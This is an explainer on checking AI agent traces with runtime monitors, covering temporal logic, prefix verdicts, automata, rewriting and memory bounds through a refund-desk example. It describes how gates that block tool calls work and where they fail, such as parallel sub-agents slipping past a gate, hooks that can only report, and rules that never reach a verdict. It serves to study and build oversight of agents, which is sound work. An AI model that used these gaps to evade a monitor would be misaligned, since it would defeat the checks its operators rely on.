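# Checking long and nested AI agent traces event by event

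## Agent traces and what it means to check them as they arrive

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that search a database, send an email, edit a file or move money. The software around the model, called the harness, runs each tool call, returns the result to the model and logs both. That log, in time order, is the agent trace, and each entry is an event. While the agent is still working, only the first part of the trace exists, and that part is called a prefix.

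Checking a trace means comparing it with rules such as "no payment without approval". Runtime verification, the field that does this for software in general, is older than language-model agents. Its main tool is the monitor, a program that reads events one at a time, updates a stored state and reports a verdict on whether the rule is satisfied, violated or still open. A good monitor never rereads events, which helps when the trace is long and the agent is about to take an action that can't be undone.

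Checking an agent's final answer is not enough without checking its trace. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer can be correct even if the agent lacked good grounds for the tool calls behind it. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about code, with the same prompts and identical final answers but different traces. Checking each tool call by itself isn't enough either. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks whose individual steps mostly look ordinary. A bank transfer may be dangerous because of where the account number came from, several events earlier.

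### What goes into a trace

Kekatos and colleagues count only user messages, the model's messages, tool calls and tool results as events in a trace. Wang and colleagues also count retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents. Whether a trace includes the model's private reasoning depends on the harness.

Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a concrete log format for coding agents in *Agentic process evidence*. Each session log has an identifier, the name and version of the harness, and a timeline in which every event has its own identifier, a kind and a timestamp. For each tool call, the harness writes one event with the arguments before the tool runs and another with the result afterwards. Both events carry the same call identifier. The call can be stopped only between these two events. They also store a cryptographic hash of each log, which is a short fixed-length fingerprint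 that anyone can recompute from the file. It is practically impossible to find a different file with the same hash, so a later edit shows up as a mismatch.

Some designs set rules for the log's structure that a program can test. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes a transcript file that can only be appended to. Every entry must fall between a turn's start and end markers, and every tool use must have exactly one result.

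### Sub-agents

An agent can hand part of its job to another agent. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, which documents a toolkit for building agents, describes starting a sub-agent as a tool call. The parent passes a prompt to a separate model instance, which works through the task in its own conversation and returns only its final message. A checker that reads only the parent's conversation therefore gets the prompt and the final message but misses every tool call the sub-agent made.

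The missing events do exist, and in the same toolkit, messages from inside a sub-agent carry the identifier of the tool call that started it, so a program can put them in their place. Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file* describes a similar arrangement on disk for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each sub-agent has its own trace file, alongside a small manifest that names the parent's tool call. Somebody still has to merge those files to get one sequence to check. Sub-agents can also start their own sub-agents, down to a depth limit at which Anthropic withholds the tool for starting more from ordinary sub-agents.

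A trace is nested if its start and end events match like brackets, as they would if the parent always waited for its sub-agent to finish. In Anthropic's default setup, the parent instead gets an immediate reply that the sub-agent has launched, carries on, and receives the report in a later turn. The result of the launching call therefore doesn't mark the end of the sub-agent's work, and several sub-agents can work at once, with their events interleaved. Explicit records of starts and ends help here, and OpenAI's agent toolkit provides them by notifying a tracing program whenever a span starts or ends. A span is the log record of one operation, with a link to the operation that started it.

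### A refund desk in ten events

Take a shop that lets agents handle refunds. A main agent looks up the customer's account and calls two sub-agents, one after the other. The refunder gets approval and pays, then the mailer writes to the customer to confirm. Indentation marks the nesting:

```
(1)  call main
(2)     lookup returns account A for order 17
(3)     call refunder
(4)        approve 17
(5)        refund 17 to A
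(6)     return refunder
(7)     call mailer
(8)        confirm 17
(9)     return mailer
(10) return main
```

Each event also has a timestamp and the identity of the agent it belongs to. The example simplifies the log by showing each tool call on one line, where a real log would have two. It also assumes that the harness writes the "approve 17" entry when someone entitled to approve has done so. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) states that a model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence of approval.

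The shop has six rules.

- **R1.** No refund of an order without an earlier approval of that order that nobody has revoked.
- **R2.** Every refund is later confirmed.
- **R3.** Refunds go only to accounts that a lookup returned.
- **R4.** At most three refunds in any hour.
- **R5.** An approval counts only within the sub-agent that obtained it.
- **R6.** Two parallel sub-agents never refund the same order.

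The ten events obey all six. The rules differ in what a monitor must remember and in when it can decide.

The six rules are close to rules that researchers already try on agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also opens with a refund policy, which requires prior approval and caps the amount. Kekatos and colleagues sort such rules into four classes. Some rules need only the current call, such as a ban on one tool. Others, like R1 and R3, depend on data from earlier in the trace. A third class, which includes R4, involves a time window; one of their examples limits how often an agent may operate a device within six hours. The last class depends on the meaning of free text, and none of the six rules belongs to it. A person or a model reader, which is a language model that reads the trace and judges it, would have to decide whether the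 mailer's message to the customer is honest.

### Always, eventually, once and since

English is imprecise about order and time, so runtime verification uses temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Knowing four of its operators is enough to follow most of the literature on agents.

- *Always P* means that P holds at every event of the trace.
- *Eventually P* means that P holds at the current event or at some later one.
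- *Once P* means that P holds at the current event or held at some earlier one.
- *P since Q* means that Q held at some point up to now, and that P has held at every event after that point, the current one included.

*Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) takes *since* as basic and derives *once* from it. "Once Q" is equivalent to "true since Q", because "true" holds everywhere and so adds no condition.

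R1 now reads: always, if an event refunds order x, then "no revocation of x" since "approval of x". R2 reads: always, if an event refunds order x, then eventually an event confirms x. R3 reads: always, if an event refunds money to account a, then once a lookup returned a. R3 is rather loose. A lookup for order 17 returned account A, so R3 also allows the agent to pay the refund for order 18 into A. A shop that wanted to prevent this would have to tie the account to the order.

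Operators can limit how far back a rule looks. Ferrando's example is an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident. Before a repair, his rule requires an approval at most six steps back and a saved checkpoint at most three steps back. Each step is an event that the monitor receives, so filtering out events to save work can change what the rule means. The remaining events move closer together, and an approval that was too old can fall within the six-step limit.

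### Rereading or updating

The obvious way to check a growing trace is to read it again from the top whenever an event arrives. The first event costs one read, the second costs two, and so on, which for n events adds up to

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

reads, on the order of n squared. The refund desk costs 55 reads for its ten events, and nobody would care. A trace of 10,000 events costs 50,005,000. With a model reader in the role of checker, each of those reads also costs tokens. Checking only at every hundredth event brings the total down to 505,000, but a trace twice as long still costs about four times as much, and now up to 99 events go by before anyone looks.

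A monitor reads each event once, so 10,000 events cost 10,000 updates. Ferrando's definition has these parts:

- a set of possible states, with one state to start from;
- an update function, which takes the old state and the new event and gives the new state;
- a verdict function, which takes the state and gives the verdict, or no verdict yet.

If the old state is q and the event is e, the monitor computes q′ = update(q, e) and reports verdict(q′). Hublet and colleagues let the output depend on both the old state and the incoming event, so the monitor need not store its last verdict. Otherwise, the two definitions serve the same purpose. Programmers call this pattern a fold. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that uses a fold for the agent's own bookkeeping. It folds over an append-only log to determine whether the next step is a notice to the model, another model call or the end of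 the turn.

Hublet and colleagues give a worked case. A system must notify a user within 30 days of processing the user's data. Their monitor stores two values, the current time and the time of the earliest processing event that no notification has followed. Suppose the system processes data on day 0 and again on day 10. The second value stays at 0, because the older event is the one that will miss its deadline first. A notification on day 20 would clear it. Without one, an event on day 31 brings the difference to 31 days and the monitor reports a violation. A million other events in between would change nothing except the clock. (If no event at all arrives on day 31, the monitor stays silent until one does.)

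The definition alone doesn't guarantee a saving, which depends on a small state being enough to check the rule. Hublet and colleagues mention a "very inefficient" way to monitor *since*, which is to store the whole prefix and recompute the answer at every step. This meets the definition, but the state is the entire trace, and the monitor repeats the quadratic work it was supposed to avoid. Even a sensible monitor can slow down as its state grows, because each update may have to search through what it has stored.

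### Finished logs, growing logs and actions that have not happened yet

A monitor is simplest to use on a finished log. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) calls this offline monitoring, in which the system stores its events while it runs and the checker gets them afterwards. The checker doesn't slow the agent down beyond the time spent logging. *Efficient Offline Monitoring of Linear Temporal Logic with Bit Vectors* (2020) notes that a program can index a stored trace, rewind it or skip ahead, which a live checker can't do. A replay runs a monitor over a recorded trace without running the agent again. This allows a fair comparison of several rules on the same behaviour, but it cannot prevent anything in the recorded run.

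The monitor reads a growing log while the agent works and can raise an alarm before the agent finishes. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) does this for a small demonstration system from Google, in which a weather agent hands greetings and farewells to two other agents. A hook in the harness reports every tool call just before it runs. One rule requires a transfer to the greeting agent to be followed by a call to its greeting tool and then a transfer back.

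A monitor that checks events as they arrive sees only the trace so far. This seems to hurt language-model monitors in particular. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), language models that judged reasoning traces step by step did worse than those that judged the whole trace at once. The weakest step-by-step judge left only about 18% of the sound traces unflagged, and the best left about 97%. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of judging early, because the step-by-step judges also received the trace in pieces and had to decide again at each one.

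A monitor can also check an action before it takes effect. The harness holds the tool call while the monitor updates on the proposed event, then releases or blocks the call according to the verdict. The checker need not change. Xiao and colleagues compile each rule into one small automaton and use it both to gate live actions and to score recorded traces. The connection to the agent must change, however, because, as Ferrando stresses, a hook that only reports a call cannot hold it.

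A monitor used to block requests can keep blocking valid ones after a single violation, a problem that doesn't arise when it only reads a log. Suppose the refunder tries to refund order 17 before the approval arrives, and the gate blocks it. The approval comes, and the refunder tries again. The first attempt permanently violated the rule "always, no request for an unapproved refund", so a harness that blocks whenever the monitor reports a violation will block the second, valid request too. Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects. The gate decides whether the current request is acceptable given what has actually happened, while a separate audit monitor can keep the failed attempt on record. Resetting the monitor's state after each blocked call is riskier because it can erase an approval or a revocation that the next decision needs.

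Ferrando also proves that a gate of this kind keeps the completed effects within the rule, given four assumptions. Every effect must pass through the gate. The gate must handle requests one at a time, so that it checks each against the true history. It must reject every request that would break the rule. A rejection, or a crash of the monitor, must stop the call. The proof is a short induction. The empty history satisfies the rule, a blocked call leaves the history unchanged, and a released call has passed the check.

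The assumption that requests are handled one at a time is hard to maintain when sub-agents run in parallel. If two of them ask to refund order 17 at the same time, the gate may check both requests against a history with no refund yet and release both, which breaks R6. To prevent this, the harness must check and release each call as a single step.

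## Proofs about prefixes: what an unfinished trace can settle

A gate has to act on a prefix, so it helps to know which verdicts a prefix can support. We can work this out by proof, without experiments. The proofs hold for every agent, whatever model it runs, provided that the log is complete and in order, but they don't establish that the rule being checked is the right one.

### Good prefixes and bad prefixes

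The usual definitions are those of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. They imagine that the trace runs on forever and sort prefixes by what could still follow. A prefix is *bad* for a rule if every continuation breaks the rule, and *good* if every continuation satisfies it. The verdict follows directly:

- violated, if the prefix is bad;
- satisfied, if the prefix is good;
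- open, if some continuations satisfy the rule and others break it.

One of their examples is a program that must not start a thread before its initialisation has finished. The rule is permanently violated if a thread starts first and permanently satisfied if initialisation finishes first, whatever the program does later. Until one of these happens, the verdict is open, and a monitor with only two verdicts would have to report the rule as satisfied or violated before either is settled.

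Every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one, so a bad or good prefix keeps its status as the trace grows. A monitor that follows the definition therefore never changes a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied", and it can stop checking that rule once it has reported either. Francalanza and Cini (2020), in *Computer Says No*, require this of any monitor that works on partial traces. Under the definition, the earliest a monitor can raise an alarm is at the end of the shortest bad prefix.

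At the refund desk, R1 forbids refunds without an earlier approval that still stands. Events 1 to 3 contain no refund, so the verdict is open. Event 4 approves order 17, but the verdict stays open because the agent might still refund order 18 without approval. Event 5 refunds order 17 under a valid approval, and events 6 to 10 contain no refund, so the verdict is still open after all ten events. If event 4 were missing, the verdict would change to violated at event 5, because no later event can put an approval before that refund.

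R2 requires a confirmation after every refund. Its verdict is open after events 1 to 4. At event 5 a confirmation is due, but the mailer may still send one, so the verdict stays open through event 7. Event 8 is the confirmation, but another refund could follow and go unconfirmed, so the verdict stays open to the end. It would also be open after every event if event 8 were missing, so a three-valued monitor for R2 gives the same output for a desk that confirms its refunds and a desk that never does.

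### Safety rules and their mirror image

R1 is a safety rule, which means every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. Here that prefix ends at the first refund without a valid approval. The same argument works for any rule of the form "always P" if P depends only on the current event and earlier ones, because later events can't change whether P held. R3, R4, R5 and R6 all have this form.

Conversely, a rule is a co-safety rule if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. "Eventually a lookup finds order 17" is one, and the lookup that finds the order completes the good prefix. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) states as a theorem that a rule is a safety rule exactly when its negation is a co-safety rule, and that a bad prefix for the rule is a good prefix for the negation. A few rules are both, such as "The next event is a lookup", because one more event settles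 whether the rule is satisfied or violated.

To check quickly whether a rule about the future is a safety rule, one can rewrite it so that "not" stands only in front of single facts. If the result contains no "until", the rule is a safety rule. Here, "P until Q" means that Q holds at some point, now or later, and P holds at every event before that point. "Eventually P" counts as an "until" because it abbreviates "true until P". A safety rule written in a roundabout way can fail this test. An exact test exists, but deciding whether a rule is a safety rule is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast in the worst case.

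### Rules that stay open forever

R2 is a response rule, and it has no bad prefix. However negligent the agent has been, the trace can still satisfy R2 if it continues with one confirmation for each unconfirmed refund and only lookups after that. R2 has no good prefix either, because any prefix can be followed by a new refund that nobody ever confirms. The same argument applies to every rule that requires an answer to each request but sets no time limit. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, make the same observation about requests and acknowledgements, and they consider it a real problem because engineers write such rules very often.

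No prefix can settle an "infinitely often" property either. Suppose a long-running agent must report to its operator infinitely many times. The agent may stop reporting forever after a thousand reports, or it may begin an endless series of reports after a prefix that contains none.

A prefix is *ugly* if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so a final verdict always remains possible. Even the empty prefix is ugly for R2. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 rules from a public collection of temporal specifications for software, and 43 of those monitors had only one state, which always output "open". The collection predates language-model agents and may not resemble the rules people write for them, but it suggests that unmonitorable rules aren't rare.

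All safety and co-safety rules are monitorable, and so are some others. One of their formulas can be read as a rule about file access: an agent must either only ever read, or confine itself to reading and to writing in a sandbox until a person signs off. A sign-off completes a good prefix, and a write outside the sandbox before the sign-off completes a bad one. The rule is monitorable because one or the other always remains possible until a verdict is reached. However, an agent that reads forever satisfies the rule, while one that writes in the sandbox forever without a sign-off breaks it, and the monitor reports "open" forever for both. So the monitor may never reach a verdict, even on a monitorable rule. For a safety rule, by contrast, if the monitor stays at "open" along the whole infinite trace, the trace satisfies the rule.

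### A deadline, or a check at the end

One way to get a verdict on R2 is to add a deadline, such as requiring a confirmation within 24 hours of every refund. R2 then becomes a safety rule because, as with the 30-day notice in the earlier example, a missing confirmation is a certain violation at the first event past the deadline. The new rule is also stricter, since a confirmation after 25 hours would violate it but satisfied the old R2. The harness must supply clock events in case no other events are logged after the deadline.

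The deadline should be in hours if the shop means hours. Bauer and colleagues warn against using a count of events to measure time, since other events may arrive at any rate. In the second half of their paper, they construct monitors for timed rules. These monitors keep a set of constraints on when future events may occur, such as "a confirmation between now and 14:00 tomorrow", and report a violation when the constraints can no longer all be met.

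The other repair is a check at the end of the session. *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, by Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, counts an "always" that is still pending when the trace ends as true and a pending "eventually" as false. Under this convention, a refund without a confirmation makes R2 false. At the end of the session, the system by Xiao and colleagues first sends the agent a message for every pending obligation, and counts a violation only if the agent still doesn't meet the obligation.

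This changes the meaning of "eventually" to "before the session ends". If the shop sends its confirmations in a nightly batch, after the agent has finished, every refund will fail the check. The harness must also define when a session ends. If an agent runs for weeks without a break, the check gives no verdict for weeks. A shop that cares about prompt confirmations probably wants the deadline, while one that only needs every refund confirmed by the end of the session can use the check.

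### Four verdicts on a finite trace

The end-of-session check treats the trace as finite, and the version of temporal logic for finite traces is usually written LTLf. Most operators keep their meaning, except that "eventually" and "until" must be satisfied before the trace ends. "Next" has two versions because the last event has no next event. At that event, *strong next P* is always false and *weak next P* is always true. If a receipt must come right after each payment, a trace that ends on a payment fails under the strong version and passes under the weak one.

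Some rules mean something quite different on finite traces. "Always eventually a report" requires infinitely many reports on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires only that the last event be a report. No event follows the last one, so "eventually a report" holds there only if that event is itself a report. If it is, every earlier event has a report after it, so the rule holds for the whole trace.

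A rule can be evaluated as true or false after every event by treating the trace as if the session had stopped there. The 2008 report by Bauer and colleagues uses this value to split the verdict "open" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". They wanted a monitor to give a final verdict as soon as no later event could overturn it, and not before. None of the finite-trace logics they compared met both this demand and their two requirements on "next" and "not".

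Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, apply the four verdicts to LTLf. A rule is *permanently satisfied* or *permanently violated* if no finite continuation can change its value. It is *currently satisfied* or *currently violated* if some continuation can. The refund desk now looks like this:

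| After event | R1 | R1 without event 4 | R2 | R2 without event 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, up to the approval | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| 5, refund | currently satisfied | permanently violated | currently violated | currently violated |
| 6–7 | currently satisfied | permanently violated | currently violated | currently violated |
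| 8, confirmation | currently satisfied | permanently violated | currently satisfied | (no event) |
| 9–10 | currently satisfied | permanently violated | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| End of session | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated |

The two versions of R2 differ from event 9 on, whereas the three-verdict scheme showed no difference between them. Winkler and colleagues note that every LTLf formula is monitorable. For R2, this means only that the monitor has something useful to report after each event, because R2 never becomes permanently true or permanently false before the session ends.

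A gate should treat current and permanent violations differently. Every refund makes R2 currently violated, even if the mailer confirms it a moment later, so a gate that blocked on "currently violated" would block all refunds. Xiao and colleagues block a call only if it makes the violation permanent. "Currently violated" is better used as a reminder that the agent still has an obligation to meet.

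### When the live verdict and the final verdict agree

Someone who tests a rule on finished logs would like the live monitor to reach the same result. For safety rules it does. Xiao and colleagues, who call their system ContrAgent, prove that a complete trace breaks a safety rule if and only if the exact live verdict was "permanently violated" after some prefix of it. (Their rules can also carry an assumption about the agent's surroundings, and the result is for traces that meet it.)

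To prove this, first suppose the complete trace breaks the rule. By the definition of a safety rule, it has a bad prefix, and the live verdict at the end of that prefix was "permanently violated". Conversely, suppose the live verdict was "permanently violated" after some prefix. Then every continuation of that prefix breaks the rule, including the complete trace.

R2 shows why the condition is needed. If the confirmation never comes, the finished log breaks R2, yet no live verdict was a permanent violation. The first half of the proof fails because R2 has no bad prefix to start from, so a response rule without a deadline needs an end-of-session check in addition to the live monitor. The result also applies only when both verdicts are on the same trace. Once a gate blocks a call, the agent may carry on differently, and the theorem does not cover traces that were not recorded.

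### Building the monitor as an automaton

A program can't compute the verdicts by inspecting every continuation, because there are infinitely many. The standard solution is a finite automaton, which is a monitor with a fixed number of states. For R1 and a single order, three states are enough: *not approved*, *approved* and *violated*. An approval moves the monitor to *approved*, and a revocation moves it back to *not approved*. A refund while the monitor is in *not approved* moves it to *violated*, where it stays.

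The general construction by Bauer and colleagues starts from two automata on infinite traces, one for the rule and one for its negation. For each state, an algorithm checks whether the automaton accepts any infinite continuation from there. If the rule's automaton cannot be in any such state after the trace so far, no continuation satisfies the rule, and the verdict is "violated". If the negation's automaton cannot be in any such state, every continuation satisfies the rule, and the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise the verdict is "open". The construction then makes both automata deterministic, so that each is in exactly one state at a time, combines them and removes redundant states. The resulting automaton gives exact verdicts at the earliest possible event, and no deterministic automaton that gives the same verdicts has fewer states.

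The monitor can be much larger than the formula. Translating the formula into an automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making the automaton deterministic can do so again. For a formula of length n, the worst case is on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which taken literally is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. No construction can avoid this, because some formulas need a deterministic monitor of doubly exponential size.

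In practice, single rules rarely come near it. Bauer and colleagues found that the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula for the 54 rules in the collection that did allow verdicts. The number of states becomes a problem when somebody joins many rules with "and" and builds one automaton for all of them. Winkler and colleagues describe this as normal in business process monitoring, and in their experiments the automaton construction ran out of time on large formulas. A separate small monitor for each rule avoids the growth but can miss a conflict between rules, as the next example shows.

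### Rewriting the rule instead

The alternative is to build nothing in advance and rewrite the formula at each event, keeping only what later events must still satisfy. The current formula serves as the monitor's state. "Eventually P" disappears if P holds now and otherwise stays unchanged. "Always P" becomes whatever P still requires, plus "always P" for the rest of the trace. For R2 and one order, the refund at event 5 turns the formula into "R2, and eventually a confirmation". Events 6 and 7 leave it unchanged, and event 8 removes the added part, leaving R2.

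The formula could grow without limit, since a second refund of the same order adds a second "eventually a confirmation", so a simplifier has to merge the copies. Barringer and colleagues prove that, with their simplifications, the formula never grows beyond the order of m · 2ᵐ, where m is the size of the original formula, however long the trace. This bound is singly exponential, whereas the automaton's size can be doubly exponential. They also tried their tool on a planetary rover's 35,000-line C++ controller and found a previously unknown error in the first run.

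A rewriting monitor reports a violation when the formula simplifies to "false". This is sound, meaning that every violation it reports is real. But Xiao and colleagues, who use rewriting in their own system, acknowledge that the report can come after the earliest prefix that guarantees a violation. The simplifier may not detect that the remaining parts of the formula contradict each other.

Suppose the shop adds a rule that once a customer has opted out of messages, no confirmation may follow. It monitors this together with R2, as one formula. The agent refunds an order, the customer opts out, and two lookups follow before the session ends. Besides the two rules themselves, this is what remains after each event:

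```
refund     eventually a confirmation
opt-out    eventually a confirmation, and always no confirmation
lookup     eventually a confirmation, and always no confirmation
lookup     eventually a confirmation, and always no confirmation
end        "eventually" counts as false: violated
```

After the opt-out, the trace can no longer satisfy both rules, because no continuation can both contain a confirmation and not contain one. An exact monitor reports the violation there. A monitor whose simplifier handles only "and", "or", "true" and "false" is left with two requirements, neither of which is false by itself, so it reports "open" until the trace ends. If the mailer sent a confirmation instead of one of the lookups, this monitor would report the violation at that event. A gate could still hold the message back, but nobody would have been warned when the conflict arose. Two separate monitors,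 one for each rule, also miss the conflict at the opt-out even if each is exact, because neither rule is permanently violated on its own.

Winkler and colleagues remove the delay by adding a solver, a program that determines whether any trace can satisfy a formula. At each event their monitor rewrites the formula in two ways. The first treats the event as the last and gives the current truth value. The second gives what later events would have to satisfy, and the solver checks whether that is possible. If the rule is currently violated and no further events can satisfy what remains, the violation is permanent. In the opt-out example, the solver would find the contradiction at the second event. The drawback is that the solver has to run while the agent is running, whereas the heavy computation for an automaton is finished by then.

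They compared the two methods on formulas and event logs that included real business processes. Rewriting with a solver handled 18% more benchmarks than the automaton, which timed out on large formulas. Where both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast. Running both in parallel handled about 30% more benchmarks than the automaton alone. The tests did not use agent traces, but the results carry over fairly well, so an automaton is the better choice for a handful of short rules and rewriting is better for a long policy joined into one formula.

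Numbers make exact verdicts harder. Suppose a rule requires a counter to rise at every event and to equal 2 at some point. After readings of 0 and 3, the rule is permanently violated, because the counter has passed 2 and can't return to it without falling. An automaton that treats "rises" and "equals 2" as unrelated facts reports only a current violation, which later events could still fix. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) proves that no algorithm gives exact verdicts for all rules that compare numbers across events. Algorithms exist for rules that compare numbers only within a single event, and for some restricted kinds of comparison across events.

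### Checking the trace directly

A third option is to evaluate the formula directly on the trace so far, without an automaton or a rewritten formula. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) does this in time polynomial in the lengths of the formula and the trace. The method gives the right verdict only if every bad prefix is *informative*, which means roughly that the events in the prefix already contain a complete explanation of the violation.

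Not every formula meets this condition, and whether one does can depend on how it is worded. Bauer and colleagues give the example "always: P, or next false". Because "false" can never hold, this formula is equivalent to "always P" on infinite traces. Yet after an event without P, the explanation still depends on the next event, so the prefix becomes informative one event late. With "always: P, or eventually false", the prefix never becomes informative, because the explanation would have to rule out "false" at every future event.

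Brunello and colleagues call a formula intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative. They prove that every formula in the safety fragment of LTLf has this property, and that the corresponding result holds for the co-safety fragment, so these formulas don't need to be tested. Formulas on infinite traces still need a test, but it takes far less memory for formulas in these fragments than for arbitrary ones.

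Direct checking scales better with the size of the formula, but the work still grows with the length of the trace. A checker that evaluates the formula from scratch at every event has to reread the log each time. Direct checking therefore suits occasional checks, such as one before each payment, better than a check at every event of a long run.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules are beyond all of these methods because they depend on more than one trace. Suppose the shop must give the same decision to any two customers with the same claim. The log of one session shows that the agent refused Ann a refund. The shop has followed the rule if the agent refuses everyone with Ann's claim, but has broken it if the agent paid Bob on the same claim yesterday. Ann's trace is identical in both cases, and it is complete, so waiting for more events won't help.

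Researchers call such a rule a hyperproperty, a condition on a set of traces. A monitor that compares Ann's and Bob's traces can report a violation as soon as the two decisions differ. It can't confirm the rule, because even after a thousand consistent pairs, the next customer might be treated differently. Equal treatment therefore resembles a safety rule, except that it takes a pair of prefixes to prove a violation instead of a single one.

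A second customer with the same claim may never arrive. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, let a rule refer to traces that the monitor constructs as well as traces that it observes. Whoever writes the rule supplies the function that constructs them. For the refund desk, the function might take Ann's session, replace her name with Bob's and work out the decision from the shop's written policy. The verdict is then only as reliable as the function. Replaying the request through the agent instead adds another difficulty, because a language model may decide differently on two identical requests. One mismatch is enough to refute the strict rule that like claims always get like decisions, but testing whether Bob has a better chance than Ann requires comparing frequencies over many runs for each of them.

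## Proofs about memory: rules over a single sequence of events

A monitor that reads each event once must rely on its stored state for information about earlier events. The size of the state it needs depends on the rule. For many rules, we can prove an upper limit on the memory needed by giving a method that stays within that limit, and a lower limit by showing that every exact monitor needs at least that much. A monitor has bounded memory if its state doesn't grow with the length of the trace. Bounded memory is enough to check some of the refund desk's rules but not others, and the difference usually depends on data such as account numbers and amounts of money.

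### One bit for each temporal operator

Take R1 for order 17 alone. A refund needs an approval that nobody has revoked, so the monitor has to know whether "no revocation since approval" holds. This condition is about the whole trace so far, but a monitor can work it out from its own previous answer. Either the current event is an approval, or the current event is not a revocation and the condition already held one event earlier. If s(k) is the truth value after event k, then

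s(k) = approved(k) or (not revoked(k) and s(k − 1)),

where s(0) is false. Event k violates R1 if it is a refund and s(k) is false. On the ten events of the example this gives:

```
event                    s
(1) to (3)               false
(4)  approve 17          true
(5)  refund 17 to A      true     no violation
(6) to (10)              true
```

If somebody revoked the approval between events 4 and 5, s would become false and the refund would violate R1. The monitor stores only one bit, even after ten million events.

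Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, turned this recursion into a general method for rules about the past. Their first version stores the truth value of every part of the rule for both the previous event and the current one. They then noticed that most of the old values are not needed. Their example rule has nine parts, but the next update reads only three old values, one for each temporal operator. Roşu, in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, gives the method in its final form. A rule with k temporal operators about the past needs k bits, and each event takes time proportional to the length of the rule. If one operator is nested inside another, the monitor updates the inner one first, because the outer one uses its new value.

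A state of k bits can take at most 2ᵏ values, far fewer than the number of states in the doubly exponential automata that some rules about the future need. For a formula of length n, just storing the current state of such an automaton can take on the order of 2ⁿ bits. The checker needs this much memory because it reads the trace only once. Roşu notes that a checker with unrestricted access to a stored trace can evaluate such formulas in polynomial time. Stating a rule about the past directly can therefore save memory when there is a short way to do so.

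Roşu proves that safety rules can be arbitrarily hard to monitor. One seemingly harmless example involves regular expressions, which programmers often use to describe permitted sequences such as "activate, use at most once, close". If the pattern language also has "not", the memory needed to monitor a pattern of length n can reach a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is about the cube root of n. Few people would write such a pattern on purpose, but a tool that accepts the full language can't guarantee a reasonable memory limit.

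The updates take little computation. Havelund and Roşu found that evaluating the basic facts was the most computationally demanding part of their generated code. At the refund desk, this means determining whether an event is an approval, which could take a database query, or a call to a model reader if the approval is in free text. A monitor can skip some of this work. If an event is an approval, s is true, and the monitor doesn't need to check for a revocation.

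### Why R3 needs a bit for every account

The shop has many orders, so R1 needs one bit per order. R3, which allows refunds only to accounts that a lookup returned, needs a record of every such account. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* distinguishes rules without data, which need a fixed amount of memory, from rules with data, for which the number of values to store may keep growing as the trace does.

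No encoding can avoid this, as a counting argument shows. Suppose there are only three possible accounts, A, B and C. After any prefix, the lookups have returned one of eight subsets of them. Suppose also that a monitor ends up in the same state after two different prefixes, one in which lookups returned A and B, and one in which they returned only A. If the next event refunds money to B, R3 allows it after the first prefix and forbids it after the second. But the monitor is in the same state and reads the same event in both cases, so it gives the same verdict both times and is wrong in one of them.

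The argument works for any two different subsets, because some account belongs to only one of them, and a refund to that account distinguishes them. An exact monitor therefore needs a separate state for each subset. With N accounts there are 2ᴺ subsets, so the monitor needs N bits to tell them apart. Roşu uses the same argument to show that some rules with k temporal operators need k bits, so his method can't be improved on in general.

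The memory bound grows with the number of different accounts, not the number of events. A trace of a million events about ten customers needs very little memory. If the shop has a fixed numbered list of accounts, a million accounts take 125 kilobytes, at one bit each. Without such a list, the monitor must store the account names, and a million names of 20 characters take about 20 megabytes. So R3's memory is not strictly bounded, but an ordinary refund desk is unlikely to run out of memory because of it.

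### Tables of live values

A first-order monitor handles rules about data, such as "for every order x". The best-known example is MonPoly, whose algorithm comes from *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008). The algorithm replaces the single bit for each temporal operator with a table. Each row stores the data values for which the condition may hold and an age, the time since the row's starting event.

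Suppose the shop changes R1 so that an approval lapses after 24 hours. The table for "no revocation of x since an approval of x, less than 24 hours ago" has a column for the order and a column for the age. At each event the monitor does four things:

- it removes the rows of orders that the event revokes;
- it adds the elapsed time to the remaining ages;
- it removes the rows whose age has reached 24 hours;
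- it adds a row with age 0 for each order that the event approves.

A short trace then goes like this:

```
Mon 09:00   approve 17    (17, 0 h)
Mon 12:00   approve 18    (17, 3 h)  (18, 0 h)
Mon 15:00   revoke 17     (18, 3 h)
Tue 13:00   refund 18     table empty: violation
```

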